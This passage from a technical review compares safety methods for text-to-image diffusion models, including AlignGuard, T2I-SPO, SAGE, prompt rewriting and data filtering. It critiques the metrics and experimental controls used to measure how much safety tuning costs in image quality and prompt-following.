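Hypervolume can also show how much a single setting leaves out, but the result depends on the reference point. With a reference IP of 0.51 and CLIPScore of 32, the published AlignGuard model covers an area of $0.44\times0.32=0.14$, and Model Soups covers $0.37\times1.40=0.52$. With a reference CLIPScore of 28, the areas are nearly equal, at 1.90 and 2.00. A low reference score makes a one-point loss in CLIPScore look unimportant, so authors should choose the reference point before they see the results.

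None of these curves is precise. When Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$, the run with the default value had an IP of 0.16 instead of the published 0.07. This difference between runs with supposedly the same settings is larger than the gap in IP between Co-Merge and Model Soups. Repeating each point with a few training seeds would show how much of the curve's shape is real.

### AlignGuard and T2I-SPO at different levels of safety

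T2I-SPO preserved harmless images better than AlignGuard in its developers' tests. It was also safer on I2P's sexual prompts, where Ruan and colleagues report an IP of 4.4% for T2I-SPO and 10.5% for AlignGuard.

The result for other kinds of harm is less clear. Ruan and colleagues compared T2I-SPO with SLD, ESD-u and UCE on all seven I2P categories but left out AlignGuard, the most similar method. T2I-SPO's average IP was 17.1%. Liu and colleagues measured 11% for AlignGuard on I2P, and the two teams' untuned models had nearly the same IP (35.5% and 36%). *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, the later paper on T2I-SPO, tests both methods on the full I2P set and also reports a lower IP for AlignGuard.

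Some of T2I-SPO's advantage on harmless prompts may therefore come from removing less unsafe content. It seems to have removed none for prompts about illegal activities, where its IP was 19.8%, almost double the untuned model's 10.2%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their training data contained too few such examples.

Even the average is uncertain. T2I-SPO's default setting has an IP of 17.1% in the main comparison but 22.1% in the tests of $\lambda$. SLD's IP is 20.1%, so T2I-SPO is safer than SLD by the first result and less safe by the second. The two tests may have used different I2P prompts.

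Raising $\lambda$ to 0.25 lowered T2I-SPO's IP only to 21.5%, so none of its published settings come close to AlignGuard's safety on I2P. Making AlignGuard less strict would be easier than making T2I-SPO that safe. If AlignGuard's Model Soups version did as well on I2P as on CoProV2, it could match or beat T2I-SPO's safety while losing about a tenth of a CLIPScore point. That might reverse the ranking for broad safety, though T2I-SPO would probably keep its lead on sexual content.

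### Quality tuning can hide the cost of safety

T2I-SPO improved ImageReward on harmless prompts, but some of that gain may come from training on general preferences as well as safety. Ruan and colleagues used PickScore to help choose the preferred images, and they included harmless pairs from Pick-a-Pic to preserve human preferences and counter any bias from the harmful prompts. Adding those pairs makes sense for building a good model, but training on general preferences makes it harder to measure the effect of safety tuning alone.

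Let $Q_0$ be the untuned model's quality, $Q_q$ its quality after training only on general preferences, and $Q_{qs}$ its quality after training on general preferences and safety together. The reported change is

$$Q_{qs}-Q_0=(Q_q-Q_0)+(Q_{qs}-Q_q)$$

The published change in a score combines the benefit of quality tuning with the effect of adding safety training. For example, T2I-SPO's ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 0.161 to 0.282, a gain of 0.121. If quality tuning alone would have raised the score to 0.40, then adding safety training lowered the score by 0.118. If quality tuning alone would have raised it only to 0.20, then adding safety training raised the score by a further 0.082.

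Ruan and colleagues did not publish the quality-only result. A quality-only run with $\lambda=0$ would not be a neutral control, because without the safety cost, PickScore alone would determine the preferred image in the harmful pairs. An unsafe image often matches an unsafe prompt better than its cleaned-up counterpart does, so this run could train the model to be less safe. A better control would replace the 7,000 harmful pairs with harmless ones from Pick-a-Pic and keep the number of training steps the same.

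Fu and colleagues found that quality tuning does not always improve a model, so its effect has to be measured. If quality tuning damaged a model and safety tuning did no further harm, someone comparing the final model with the untuned one would wrongly attribute the damage to safety tuning.

Two more runs would help, one with only the safety pairs and one with both kinds. Compared with the quality-only run and the untuned model, they would show whether the harmless pairs repair damage from the safety pairs or add an unrelated improvement. Each T2I-SPO run took about six hours on six consumer graphics cards, so the groups that publish these methods could easily run this experiment.

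AlignGuard needs a different control because it doesn't train on human preferences. Liu and colleagues could build image pairs from two harmless captions and choose the preferred image at random, then use the same losses, LoRA rank and merging method. Any damage would then come from the training procedure. If CLIPScore still fell by about a point, replacing unsafe images with safe ones would explain little of AlignGuard's drop.

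### When training and testing use the same signals

Ruan and colleagues trained T2I-SPO on labels from PickScore and then reported PickScore as one of their quality measures. They chose it because it already estimates image quality and how well an image matches its prompt. But training on these labels could also teach the model to reproduce PickScore's errors, which would raise its score without improving its images.

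That does not seem to have happened here, because T2I-SPO's PickScore fell slightly on all three sets of harmless prompts. The gain in ImageReward calls for more caution because this separate model was trained on the same kind of human choices as PickScore, so both may give higher scores to the same styles. One of the three prompt sets also comes from Pick-a-Pic, the source of T2I-SPO's harmless training pairs. However, ImageReward rose almost as much on HPD, which suggests that training on Pick-a-Pic prompts is not the main reason for the gain.

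The safety test also overlaps with training. Ruan and colleagues trained their safety cost model on images from 15,000 harmful prompts, drawn from sources that included I2P, and later tested T2I-SPO's safety on I2P. They do not say whether they kept the test prompts separate. The overlap probably has a limited effect on those results, because the cost model is never used directly to train the image generator and a different model, NudeNet, counted the exposed body parts. The overlap matters more when the cost model itself supplies the safety score.

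### UAScore

*The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* compares models by UAScore, which combines PickScore and the predicted safety cost into one number. On I2P's sexual prompts, UAScore is 0.302 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.651 for AlignGuard and 0.757 for T2I-SPO. T2I-SPO's training also used PickScore and the predicted safety cost to choose which images the model should prefer. AlignGuard trained on neither, so the score favours T2I-SPO.

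Quality scores are also hard to interpret on unsafe prompts. PickScore depends partly on how well the image matches the prompt, so a safety method that successfully replaces a nude figure with a clothed one may lower the score.

This matters most when two models are already fairly safe, because a safety scale that levels off near its maximum gives them similar scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a combined score is the average of a safety part and a quality part, each between 0 and 1. If the safety parts were 0.95 for AlignGuard and 0.98 for T2I-SPO, the difference in safety would account for only 0.015 of the 0.106 gap between the two models' combined scores. PickScore on sexual prompts would account for the rest.

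On the full I2P set, PickScore outweighs safety in the UAScore. AlignGuard produces far fewer unsafe images than the untuned model, but the untuned model has a slightly higher UAScore (0.696 versus 0.690) because its PickScore is 0.62 points higher. Few people would say the untuned model strikes the better balance on prompts designed to test safety. Measuring safety on unsafe prompts and quality on harmless ones would avoid this problem.

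### SPQR

SPQR, the benchmark by Alam and colleagues, measures quality on harmless prompts. It combines safety ($S$), prompt-following ($P$), quality ($Q$) and robustness ($R$) by a harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{1/S+1/P+1/Q+1/R}$$

Alam and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a high score on one measure cannot make up for a very low score on another. A collapsed model such as UCE with 723 concepts would score badly however safe it was. This is an advantage over ranking the methods by IP alone.

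For models that have not collapsed, the formula also implicitly sets how much safety counts against prompt-following. A simpler version uses only $S=1-\text{IP}$ and $P=\text{CLIPScore}/35.6$, where 35.6 is untuned SDXL's score in Liu and colleagues' tests. With this version, Model Soups scores 0.897 and the published AlignGuard model scores 0.919. Near these values, one CLIPScore point counts as much as about 0.03 of IP. The published model therefore scores higher, because its 0.07 lower IP outweighs its 1.08-point lower CLIPScore. Someone who cares more about prompt-following could reasonably choose Model Soups.

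SPQR measures robustness by fine-tuning each safety-treated model on harmless data and checking whether unsafe images return. It scores safety, prompt-following and quality before that fine-tuning, so these three scores can be compared separately from robustness. The table shows seven of the eleven concept-erasure and unlearning methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the harmonic mean of the three scores for each.

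| Method | Safety | Prompt-following | Quality | Mean of the three | Full SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.865 |
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.689 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.929 | 0.842 |
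| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.411 |

The first six methods are within 0.021 of one another before the later fine-tuning. The large gaps in full SPQR come almost entirely from robustness, so a high SPQR says little about which method best preserves harmless images. (Alam and colleagues' text gives RECE an SPQR of 0.608, but their table gives 0.956, which is what the formula produces.)

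The prompt-following scores also conflict with more detailed tests. AdvUnlearn scores higher than STEREO here, but Yousaf and colleagues found the opposite on TIFA. SPQR divides each CLIPScore by that of Stable Diffusion 3, which Alam and colleagues chose as a stable upper limit for different generators. Dividing by the score of the same generator without safety training would better show how much that training reduces prompt-following. The published table has no row for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a score of 0.96 could mean a small loss or none.

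Quality has a similar problem, because SPQR scales FID between the best and worst methods in the test. If three methods have FIDs of 20, 30 and 40, the middle one gets a quality score of 0.5, ignoring a small adjustment at the ends of the scale. Adding a collapsed model with an FID of 240 raises that score to 0.95, though the method's images have not changed. Alam and colleagues' comparison includes a collapsed model, EraseDiff, whose FID fell by 217 points after fine-tuning on harmless data and so must have been at least 217 beforehand. This makes differences among the better methods look very small.

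Alam and colleagues tested whether these choices affect the ranking. The top three methods stayed the same with a fixed FID scale from 0 to 400, unadjusted CLIPScores or different weights. This is reassuring about the order of the full scores, but it does not show that the quality scores can detect modest damage, because robustness accounts for most of the difference between the methods' full scores.

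The robustness score is hard to interpret. Its formula is $R=1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning, so a model whose safety does not change gets 0.5, not 1. Harmfulness appears to be in percentage points, since a scale from 0 to 1 could not produce the very high and low scores in the table. If so, AdvUnlearn's robustness of 0.159 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 points.

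Some of the published values do not fit the formula. SalUn's robustness of 0.726 would require harmfulness to fall by about 1 point, but its safety score of 0.998 means harmfulness started at only 0.2%, so it could not have fallen that far on the same prompts. Alam and colleagues advise readers to look at the four components as well as the combined score, but in this case the components also need checking.

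SPQR has not yet tested AlignGuard, DUO or T2I-SPO. Adding them would show whether preference tuning survives later fine-tuning better than erasure does. The table would also need results for the untuned model, and for each method at several strengths, to show how much preference tuning reduces image quality and prompt-following on harmless prompts.

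## Can a model be made safe at no cost on harmless prompts?

Every safety method has to change some of what a model generates, but in theory it needs to change very little on harmless prompts, such as a request for a picture of a birthday cake. Researchers have tried several ways of getting close to that minimum.

### How much change safety requires

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, prove the lower bound that also appears in their paper *SPOT*. It uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

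$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Let $P$ be the base model's distribution of images for one prompt, and $Q$ the safety-tuned model's. One possible event is that the image is unsafe. The distance is the largest gap over all events, so it is at least as large as the gap for this one:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)\ \ge\ P(\text{unsafe})-Q(\text{unsafe})$$

The result also holds for a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score equals the probability of scoring above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and none of those probabilities can change by more than the total variation distance.

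Averaging this bound over prompts gives a bound for a whole test set. AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's IP on I2P from 0.36 to 0.11, so the average distance on those prompts must be at least 0.25. On COCO captions, Liu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.06, so even removing every flagged image requires an average distance of only 0.06. Part of that 0.06 is probably classifier error. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained seven image generators, and a different classifier flagged only 0.5% to 1.5% of their images from safe prompts. They attribute even those flags to classifier noise.

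A simple procedure achieves this lower bound. The system generates an image, discards it if it is unsafe, and repeats until an image is safe. The resulting distribution is the base model's distribution restricted to safe images, and its distance from the original is exactly $P(\text{unsafe})$. On COCO captions, this would replace 6% of the images with ordinary safe images for the same captions and leave the rest unchanged.

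This gives a way to check whether AlignGuard's losses were necessary. Under the discard-and-retry procedure, the average CLIPScore would fall by 0.06 times the gap between the flagged images' scores and those of their replacements. To match AlignGuard's loss of 1.20 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the flagged images would have to score 20 points higher than safe images of the same captions. The untuned model's average is only 33.52, so a gap that large is very implausible. Nearly all of AlignGuard's loss must therefore come from the way it was trained.

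Lee and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why safety methods damage harmless images, but the inequality applies to each prompt separately. A distance of 0.25 on prompts about violence requires no change on prompts about giraffes. Among the existing methods they compare, safer ones tend to have a higher FID between their COCO images and the base model's, but this doesn't show that future methods must have this tradeoff. Fine-tuning may still change harmless images because it adjusts one set of weights used for every prompt, a constraint the theorem doesn't include.

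### Leaving the generator unchanged

One way to avoid side effects from shared weights is not to touch them. The method that Lee and colleagues propose changes the prompt instead. A language model judges whether the prompt is safe, and the method converts its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" into a risk score $\hat u$ between 0 and 1. The language model also proposes rewrites. The method then picks the version $c'$ of the original prompt $c$ that minimizes

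$$d(c,c')+\alpha\max\big(0,\hat u(c')-\tau\big)$$

Here $d$ is the angle between the two prompts' sentence embeddings, $\tau$ is the highest acceptable risk, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. If the original prompt's risk is no higher than $\tau$, its distance and penalty are both zero, so no rewrite can score better. The unmodified generator then produces the image, and a vision-language model checks it. If the image fails, the process starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

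The table compares this method with AlignGuard and two prompt filters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID and CLIPScore come from 3,000 COCO captions.

| Method | IP on I2P | FID | CLIPScore | COCO captions refused or rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.36 | 32.34 | 33.42 | – |
| AlignGuard | 0.11 | 38.82 | 32.27 | – |
| LatentGuard | 0.16 | 33.59 | 33.26 | 13.5% refused |
| GuardT2I | 0.09 | 38.71 | 33.20 | 32.9% refused |
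| Prompt rewriting | 0.06 | 32.46 | 33.36 | 2.3% rewritten |

Prompt rewriting was the safest method in the table and had almost no measurable effect on ordinary captions. The results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL were similar. This is good evidence that a system can be much safer without making everyday images worse. (AlignGuard's CLIPScore loss of 1.15 nearly matches the 1.20 that its developers reported, but its FID rose by 6.48 instead of 1.19.)

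The two filters show that a quality score can leave out refusals of harmless prompts. GuardT2I refused almost a third of these harmless captions, yet its CLIPScore fell by only 0.22 because the average covers only the images it allowed. If each refusal counted as zero, its CLIPScore would be about 22.3. A refusal also replaces the entire output for a caption, so the average distance from the base model would be about 0.33, several times the 0.06 needed for safety.

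Rewriting prompts and checking images requires running extra models for every request, and it works only while the operator controls the whole system. As Friedrich and colleagues point out, someone who downloads a model's weights can remove any safeguard that runs alongside it, so training is the more durable protection for openly released models.

### Combining quality and safety in the preference label

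Ruan and colleagues argue that preference tuning harms quality because developers use poor image pairs and reward only safety. Their method, T2I-SPO, changes both. It starts with a model that estimates how harmful an image is. To train it, they had GPT-4o pick the more harmful image in each of about 90,000 pairs. The model learns to give harmful images positive scores and safe images negative ones.

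At first, safe images received widely varying costs, so Ruan and colleagues added a penalty for pairs in which both images are safe:

$$(C(I_1)-\mu)^2+(C(I_2)-\mu)^2$$

$C$ is an image's safety cost, and $\mu$ is the average safety cost of a large set of safe images. The penalty pulls the safety costs of safe images towards the same value. Without it, an imperceptible difference in risk could determine which of two safe images the generator learns to prefer for a harmless prompt.

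The generator trains on 10,760 pairs. Of these, 2,495 are the harmless pairs from Pick-a-Pic. In the other 8,265, SDXL made the safe image by redrawing the harmful one to fit a safe version of the prompt. Ruan and colleagues call this inpainting, which usually means redrawing one selected region, but the process they describe starts from the whole harmful image.

The preferred image is the one with the higher PickScore minus $\lambda C$, so a safer image is preferred to one with a higher PickScore if $\lambda$ times the difference in safety cost exceeds the difference in PickScore. T2I-SPO lowered the average safety cost on I2P by about 3.5. A difference of that size outweighs a PickScore advantage of 0.18 at $\lambda=0.05$, 0.53 at the default of 0.15, and 0.88 at 0.25.

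The label records only which image had the higher combined score. If a dull image narrowly beats an attractive one because it is slightly safer, the loss counts this the same as a clear win on both quality and safety. Including quality in the combined score therefore protects quality only in pairs where it changes the winner.

The tradeoff between safety and CLIPScore worsens quickly as $\lambda$ grows. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.15 to 0.25 improved safety less than a thirtieth as much per CLIPScore point lost as raising it from 0.05 to 0.15. Even at the default setting, CLIPScore fell slightly on prompts outside COCO, while ImageReward rose. T2I-SPO therefore seems to offset some of the harm from safety tuning with other improvements, but we can't tell how large that harm is without a model trained only for quality to compare it with.

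### Preserving relationships between prompts

SAGE (Yousaf et al.) is designed to preserve image quality and prompt following on harmless prompts more directly. It builds on DES, which tunes only the text encoder, so it is not preference tuning. DES has a term that keeps the embedding of each harmless prompt close to its original position, but this term does not preserve the differences between prompts. Suppose the embeddings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 10 degrees apart, and each moves 4 degrees towards the other. Each still has a cosine similarity of 0.998 to its original position, but the two are now only 2 degrees apart.

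SAGE adds two terms. One penalizes any contraction of the embedding spread $S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\,S_{\text{base}}-S_{\text{tuned}})$$

The other compares each prompt with its 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neighbour}}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}\tilde s_{\text{tuned}}(i,j)\,\tilde s_{\text{base}}(i,j)$$

$\mathcal K$ is the set of neighbouring pairs, and $\tilde s$ is the cosine similarity of a pair, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The sum divided by $|\mathcal K|$ is the correlation between the old and new similarities. This term alone would not prevent contraction. If similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 became 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the gaps would halve but the correlation would still be 1.

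Restoring the original relationships between harmless prompts can also restore their links to nudity. To prevent this, SAGE adds the original embedding of the word "nudity" to every harmless prompt's embedding before calculating the new similarities. In a smaller test without this step, Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded on 14.0% of prompts instead of 2.8%, while CLIPScore improved by only 0.1. Harmless and unsafe meanings are apparently entangled in the encoder, which makes it harder to reach the small change that the theorem allows.

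Yousaf and colleagues added the terms to DES separately and together on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Version | TIFA | CLIPScore | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 67.6% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| DES with spread term | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
| DES with neighbour term | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| SAGE (both terms) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

Most of the TIFA loss from DES was avoidable. The neighbour term alone recovered 4.4 of the 4.7 lost points, and the full method recovered 3.8. Yousaf and colleagues prefer the full method partly because it has the highest CLIPScore, which is odd because they criticise that metric. The 0.6-point TIFA difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

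On GenEval's two-object prompts, where erasure methods most often do badly, SAGE scored 34.4 against 34.9 for the untuned model. DES scored 30.1.

The safety result may be slightly optimistic because Yousaf and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 15 using prompts from the same datasets that supply the final results. In those tests, average ASR was 1.1% with 15 neighbours, 3.3% with 20, 1.4% with 50 and 4.1% with 75. These figures show no clear trend, so some of the advantage of 15 is probably luck.

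A larger concern is that SAGE's gains shrink outside the main test, which covers only sexual content. When Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 training pairs to cover violence and other harms, SAGE's CLIPScore was 24.9, against 26.5 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. That is a loss of 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 in the main test, and SAGE's lead over DES shrank from 0.9 points to 0.2. They do not report TIFA for this version, but in their other comparisons, a CLIPScore loss of that size came with a loss of several TIFA points.

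SAGE also did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7. Its score on food questions fell from 85.8 to 79.3, although on version 1.4 it had almost eliminated DES's large loss on food. This is possibly because version 2.1 has a different text encoder, which may need different settings. SAGE was still much safer than AlignGuard on sexual content and attacks, with an average ASR of 12.2% compared with 36.5%, for about the same TIFA loss, though AlignGuard was also trained on six other kinds of harm.

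### Removing unsafe images before training

All of these methods try to repair a finished model. Friedrich and colleagues instead tested leaving unsafe images out of the training data. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator from scratch on each of seven datasets, which differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. The images came from three public collections, which included images generated by FLUX and Midjourney. The LlavaGuard classifier flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe.

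Each model then generated images from 1,000 safe prompts, 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe content, and 30,000 COCO captions for the quality scores. CLIPScore is multiplied by 100 here.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output, unsafe prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 28.1 | 26.1 | −1.226 |
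| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 27.9 | 26.0 | −1.191 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 28.0 | 26.1 | −1.189 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 27.7 | 26.0 | −1.214 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 23.8% | 0.6% | 26.3 | 26.0 | −1.215 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 26.8 | 26.1 | −1.208 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 26.0% | 1.4% | 26.5 | 25.6 | −1.209 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering does not measurably reduce image quality, and the FID and CLIPScore results support this. However, the filtered model has the lowest ImageReward, 0.035 below the model trained on the original data. With 30,000 images per model, the choice of images alone can't explain this gap, but random differences between training runs could. ImageReward also shows no steady trend as the unsafe share of the training data rises. Even if the loss is real, it is much smaller than the 0.15 to 0.27 that AlignGuard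 lost on other prompts.

However, these tests may not be sensitive enough to rule out a loss of image quality or prompt-following. Cutting the dataset from 7.94 million images to 100,000 improved FID by 1.4 points and lowered CLIPScore by only 0.4, but removing that much data probably did more harm than these scores show. On the safety-test prompts, another measure of distance from real images roughly doubled, which Friedrich and colleagues interpret as a sign of reduced variety. They did not test counting, attributes or spatial relations. All seven models have low ImageReward scores, so they may already have followed prompts too poorly for a further decline to show.

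The safety gain was also modest. Filtering reduced unsafe output on unsafe prompts by about a fifth, whereas AlignGuard cut IP on I2P by more than two-thirds. Repeated training runs also favoured the filtered data, with average unsafe rates over all test prompts of 17.7% with filtering and 21.8% without. (In the published results for both models, one row and one column contain the same five numbers, so some entries are probably wrong.)

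Replacing the text encoder made a bigger difference. With filtered data, 14.7% of images were unsafe when the generator used an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6% when it used Safe-CLIP. Friedrich and colleagues report nearly identical image quality with the two encoders. That is surprising because, in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, putting Safe-CLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered CLIPScore from 26.5 to 22.3 and almost doubled FID.

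The difference is probably because Stable Diffusion's denoiser had learned to work with the original encoder, whereas Friedrich and colleagues trained theirs with Safe-CLIP from the start. If so, much of the loss in performance from changing a text encoder comes from the mismatch with an existing denoiser, and retraining the denoiser could remove it, though that would take far more compute than fine-tuning.

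### Costs that everyday captions would miss

Researchers could also use the discard-and-retry procedure to test whether a method has eliminated the loss in image quality and prompt-following. They would generate images from harmless prompts with the untuned model, discard the unsafe ones and score the rest. If a safety-tuned model matched those scores on both everyday prompts and harmless prompts close to unsafe content, little loss would remain. If it matched them only on everyday prompts, the method would have shifted the loss to users who write the other kind.

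When Lee and colleagues' system rewrites a prompt, its instructions require fully clothed characters. This is a sensible precaution against pornography, but it would ruin a request for a classical nude or a medical illustration. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may not preserve a prompt's meaning when unsafe content is central to it. The system left 97.7% of COCO captions unchanged, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle such prompts.

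Filtering the training data could have a similar effect. LlavaGuard's categories include weapons, substance abuse, and disasters or emergencies. A model trained without the flagged images may be worse at drawing a flooded street or a museum display of swords, and COCO captions rarely describe either. But the models trained on filtered data still produced many unsafe images, so they could evidently draw some of what the filter was meant to remove.

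T2I-SPO assigns safety costs even to its harmless training pairs, because Ruan and colleagues wanted to penalize subtle risks in images that look innocent. The penalty on cost differences between safe images limits this effect, but costs are most likely to differ for borderline images.

Using quality training to offset the losses from safety tuning can make a model less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on about 3,100 attractive images, none of which their classifiers flagged as unsafe, and all seven then produced unsafe images more often. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, higher than the 20.6% that the model trained on unfiltered data had before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the models became more capable and realistic, and so better at drawing unsafe content. T2I-SPO trains for quality and safety together, which may prevent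 this, but a developer who adds quality training afterwards would need to measure safety again.
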